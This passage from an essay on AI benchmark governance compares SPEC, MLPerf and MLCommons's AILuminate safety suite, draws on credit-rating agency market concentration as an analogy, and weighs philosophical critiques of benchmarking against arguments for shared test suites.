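SPEC and TPC didn't eliminate other tests. Supercomputer rankings still use LINPACK, the business software company SAP has its own benchmark, and reviewers of consumer devices often use Geekbench. But SPEC became the usual reference for server processors and remained so as its tests became outdated and it replaced them. It released its first processor suite in 1989 and replacements in 1992, 1995, 2000, 2006 and 2017.

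AI stewards may find it harder than SPEC did to update their benchmarks in time. Processors got faster fairly steadily, so SPEC could take years to develop a new version. If an AI test suite goes from hard to solved between one model and the next, its steward doesn't have years to replace it, and an outsider with harder questions ready could take over.

### From chip speed to safety

MLCommons has tried to apply this approach to AI. Its first benchmark suite, MLPerf, began in 2018 as a joint project of companies and universities, and became part of MLCommons, then a new non-profit, in 2020. MLPerf measures how quickly hardware can train or run an AI model to a set level of quality. Companies that submit results inspect each other's entries before publication, much as SPEC's members do.

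In December 2024 MLCommons released AILuminate, a safety suite that tests how chatbots respond to prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime. It has about 24,000 prompts, half public for practice and half secret for official tests, and it gives each system one of five grades from poor to excellent.

MLPerf's success is weak evidence that AILuminate will win the same acceptance, because AILuminate grades safety rather than speed. A chip maker enters MLPerf because a fast result helps it sell chips, and its rivals can recognise an unfair trick. An AI developer gains less from a good safety grade if customers mainly compare coding scores, and it may prefer its internal tests. People also disagree far more about what counts as a harmful answer than about how many seconds a task took.

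ISO and IEC could give MLCommons's benchmark official standing without taking it over. MLCommons could submit a specification through JTC 1's route for publicly available documents, as OASIS did with OpenDocument, if the committee accepted it as a submitter. National bodies could vote on the categories, sampling rules and grading method, while MLCommons kept the secret prompts. This arrangement would fit the division between standards and suites that Roberts and Ziosi propose. It would also give MLCommons a lasting advantage, because a competitor could follow the published method but wouldn't have the same prompts.

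### More rating agencies, much the same leaders

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The US Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006 replaced an informal decision by government staff with a registration procedure, which made it easier for new agencies to gain official recognition. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Current NRSROs* lists ten registered agencies. Six of them registered on the same day in September 2007, and the most recent, Demotech, registered in 2022.

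The three largest credit rating agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, had 98.8 percent of all outstanding ratings in 2007. Their share was 96 percent in the 2012 report described in Inside Mortgage Finance's *S&P, Moody’s and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market* (2012), and 94.15 percent at the end of 2023, according to the SEC (2025). It therefore fell by less than five percentage points in sixteen years, even though entry was easier. The three agencies also earned 91.9 percent of the industry's revenue in 2023.

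The total doesn't show the large differences between markets, because government bonds account for 77 percent of all ratings. One can calculate the HHI from the shares in the SEC's figures.

| Ratings outstanding at the end of 2023 | Share of the three largest | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94 percent | 0.37 |
| Government securities | 99 percent | 0.43 |
| Corporate issuers | 86 percent | 0.29 |
| Asset-backed securities | 67 percent | 0.22 |
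| Insurance companies | 59 percent | 0.25 |

The reform explains little of the insurance figure, because the leader in that market, A.M. Best, is a long-established specialist. Asset-backed securities, which pay investors from pools of loans, are the better example of successful entry. KBRA, which registered under an earlier name in 2008, rated all 26 American deals in 2023 that pooled commercial mortgages from many borrowers, while Moody's rated half.

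Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, explains why newer agencies did better at rating loan pools than ordinary bonds. The organiser of a loan pool can easily choose different agencies for the next deal. A company that issues ordinary bonds has less choice, because investors' written rules require a rating from S&P or Moody's, and bond indexes recognise only the three largest agencies. S&P owns one family of these indexes, iBoxx. Sibthorpe works for DBRS, a smaller rival, and so has an interest in the argument, but the SEC's figures also show the difference between the two markets.

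Sibthorpe's claim that competition has got worse is less convincing. He compares S&P and Moody's combined share of the global market before the reform, about 80 percent, with figures of over 94 percent for each agency in 2024. But the 2024 figures are the share of American corporate bonds that each agency rates, and most bonds have more than one rating. In the SEC's count of all ratings, the two agencies together had about 82 percent at the end of 2023.

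Bond ratings are a useful case for AI because a bond, like a model, can have many evaluators, and the same two firms still rated almost all of them. Of the 5,588 corporate bonds that Sibthorpe counted, S&P rated 94 percent and Moody's rated 99 percent, so nearly all issuers bought both ratings. If buyers' contracts or regulations name particular AI evaluation suites, developers may add new suites but won't be able to drop the named ones.

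The comparison has limits. The 2008 financial crisis damaged the large agencies' reputation for rating loan pools, so the law was not the only thing that helped newcomers in that market. Ratings also stay outstanding for as long as the bond does, so the totals change slowly, whereas developers choose their evaluation suites again with each release. AI evaluation should therefore be easier to enter than corporate bond rating, at least until written rules start to name specific suites.

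### The power and the value of a shared yardstick

Branford and Kraft argue that concentration in benchmarking is unjust even when nobody cheats. The choice of test suite determines what counts as progress, and the developers that lead on it gain money, citations and trust, which help them lead on the next one. Smaller laboratories must compete on tests they didn't choose. Branford and Kraft draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that ordinary, individually defensible practices can together keep some groups at a disadvantage. They apply four of her forms of oppression to benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism.

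Exploitation here refers to the low and unstable pay of many people who write and label test questions. On the question of whose knowledge counts, Kraft and two colleagues earlier examined 20 question-answering suites, mostly from elite Western institutions, and found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. A model can score well on such a suite and still know little about the rest of the world.

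Branford and Kraft also question whether suites measure the skills they are named for. They cite a review of 445 suites for language models, in which more than half used a disputed definition of the skill being tested or none at all. One widely used test of offensive language scores answers with Perspective API, an outside software service that is due to close. Many researchers adopted its definition of offensiveness without choosing it, and they now depend on a tool they can't keep running.

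Supporters of shared tests can point to how hard it was to judge AI research without them. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, recall that in 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students a summer to build much of a working visual system. Researchers kept making promises of this kind, and DARPA, the American defence research agency that funded them, had no good way to tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s, DARPA began setting common problems, with public data for building systems and unseen data for testing them.

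A shared test let DARPA compare results instead of promises. Shared tests can also help outsiders. Google DeepMind had little history in structural biology, so it needed a test that the field already trusted. Its success in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest that has run since 1994, led to a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But DARPA could impose its method because it controlled the funding, which supports the critics' point that adoption often follows power.

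Freiesleben and Zezulka agree with much of the criticism about what scores mean. They treat a test suite as a measuring tool whose results support a conclusion only together with stated assumptions. A score on photographs predicts performance on new photographs if the test set is large enough, comes from the same source as the new ones and was not used to build the model. Concluding that a model is good at recognising images in general also requires evidence from other collections. They want researchers to state the intended conclusion, list what it depends on, check those conditions and narrow the claim if the evidence falls short.

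Branford and Kraft could reply that companies, newspapers and buyers usually repeat the score without its caveats, and that the steward can't stop them. I think this is their strongest point, and better instructions for researchers won't solve the problem. Their suggestion that developers promote claims of human-like reasoning for profit is weaker, because a commercial motive is a good reason to check a score but doesn't show that the score is wrong.

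The two sides disagree most about what would happen if evaluation relied less on shared test suites. Critics hope that smaller laboratories and neglected groups would gain more say over what AI should do. In safety testing, where leading developers report few common suites, those developers have gained most of the say. Small laboratories would probably benefit more from seats on the bodies that choose common questions, and from public money to write some of those questions, than from having no common questions.
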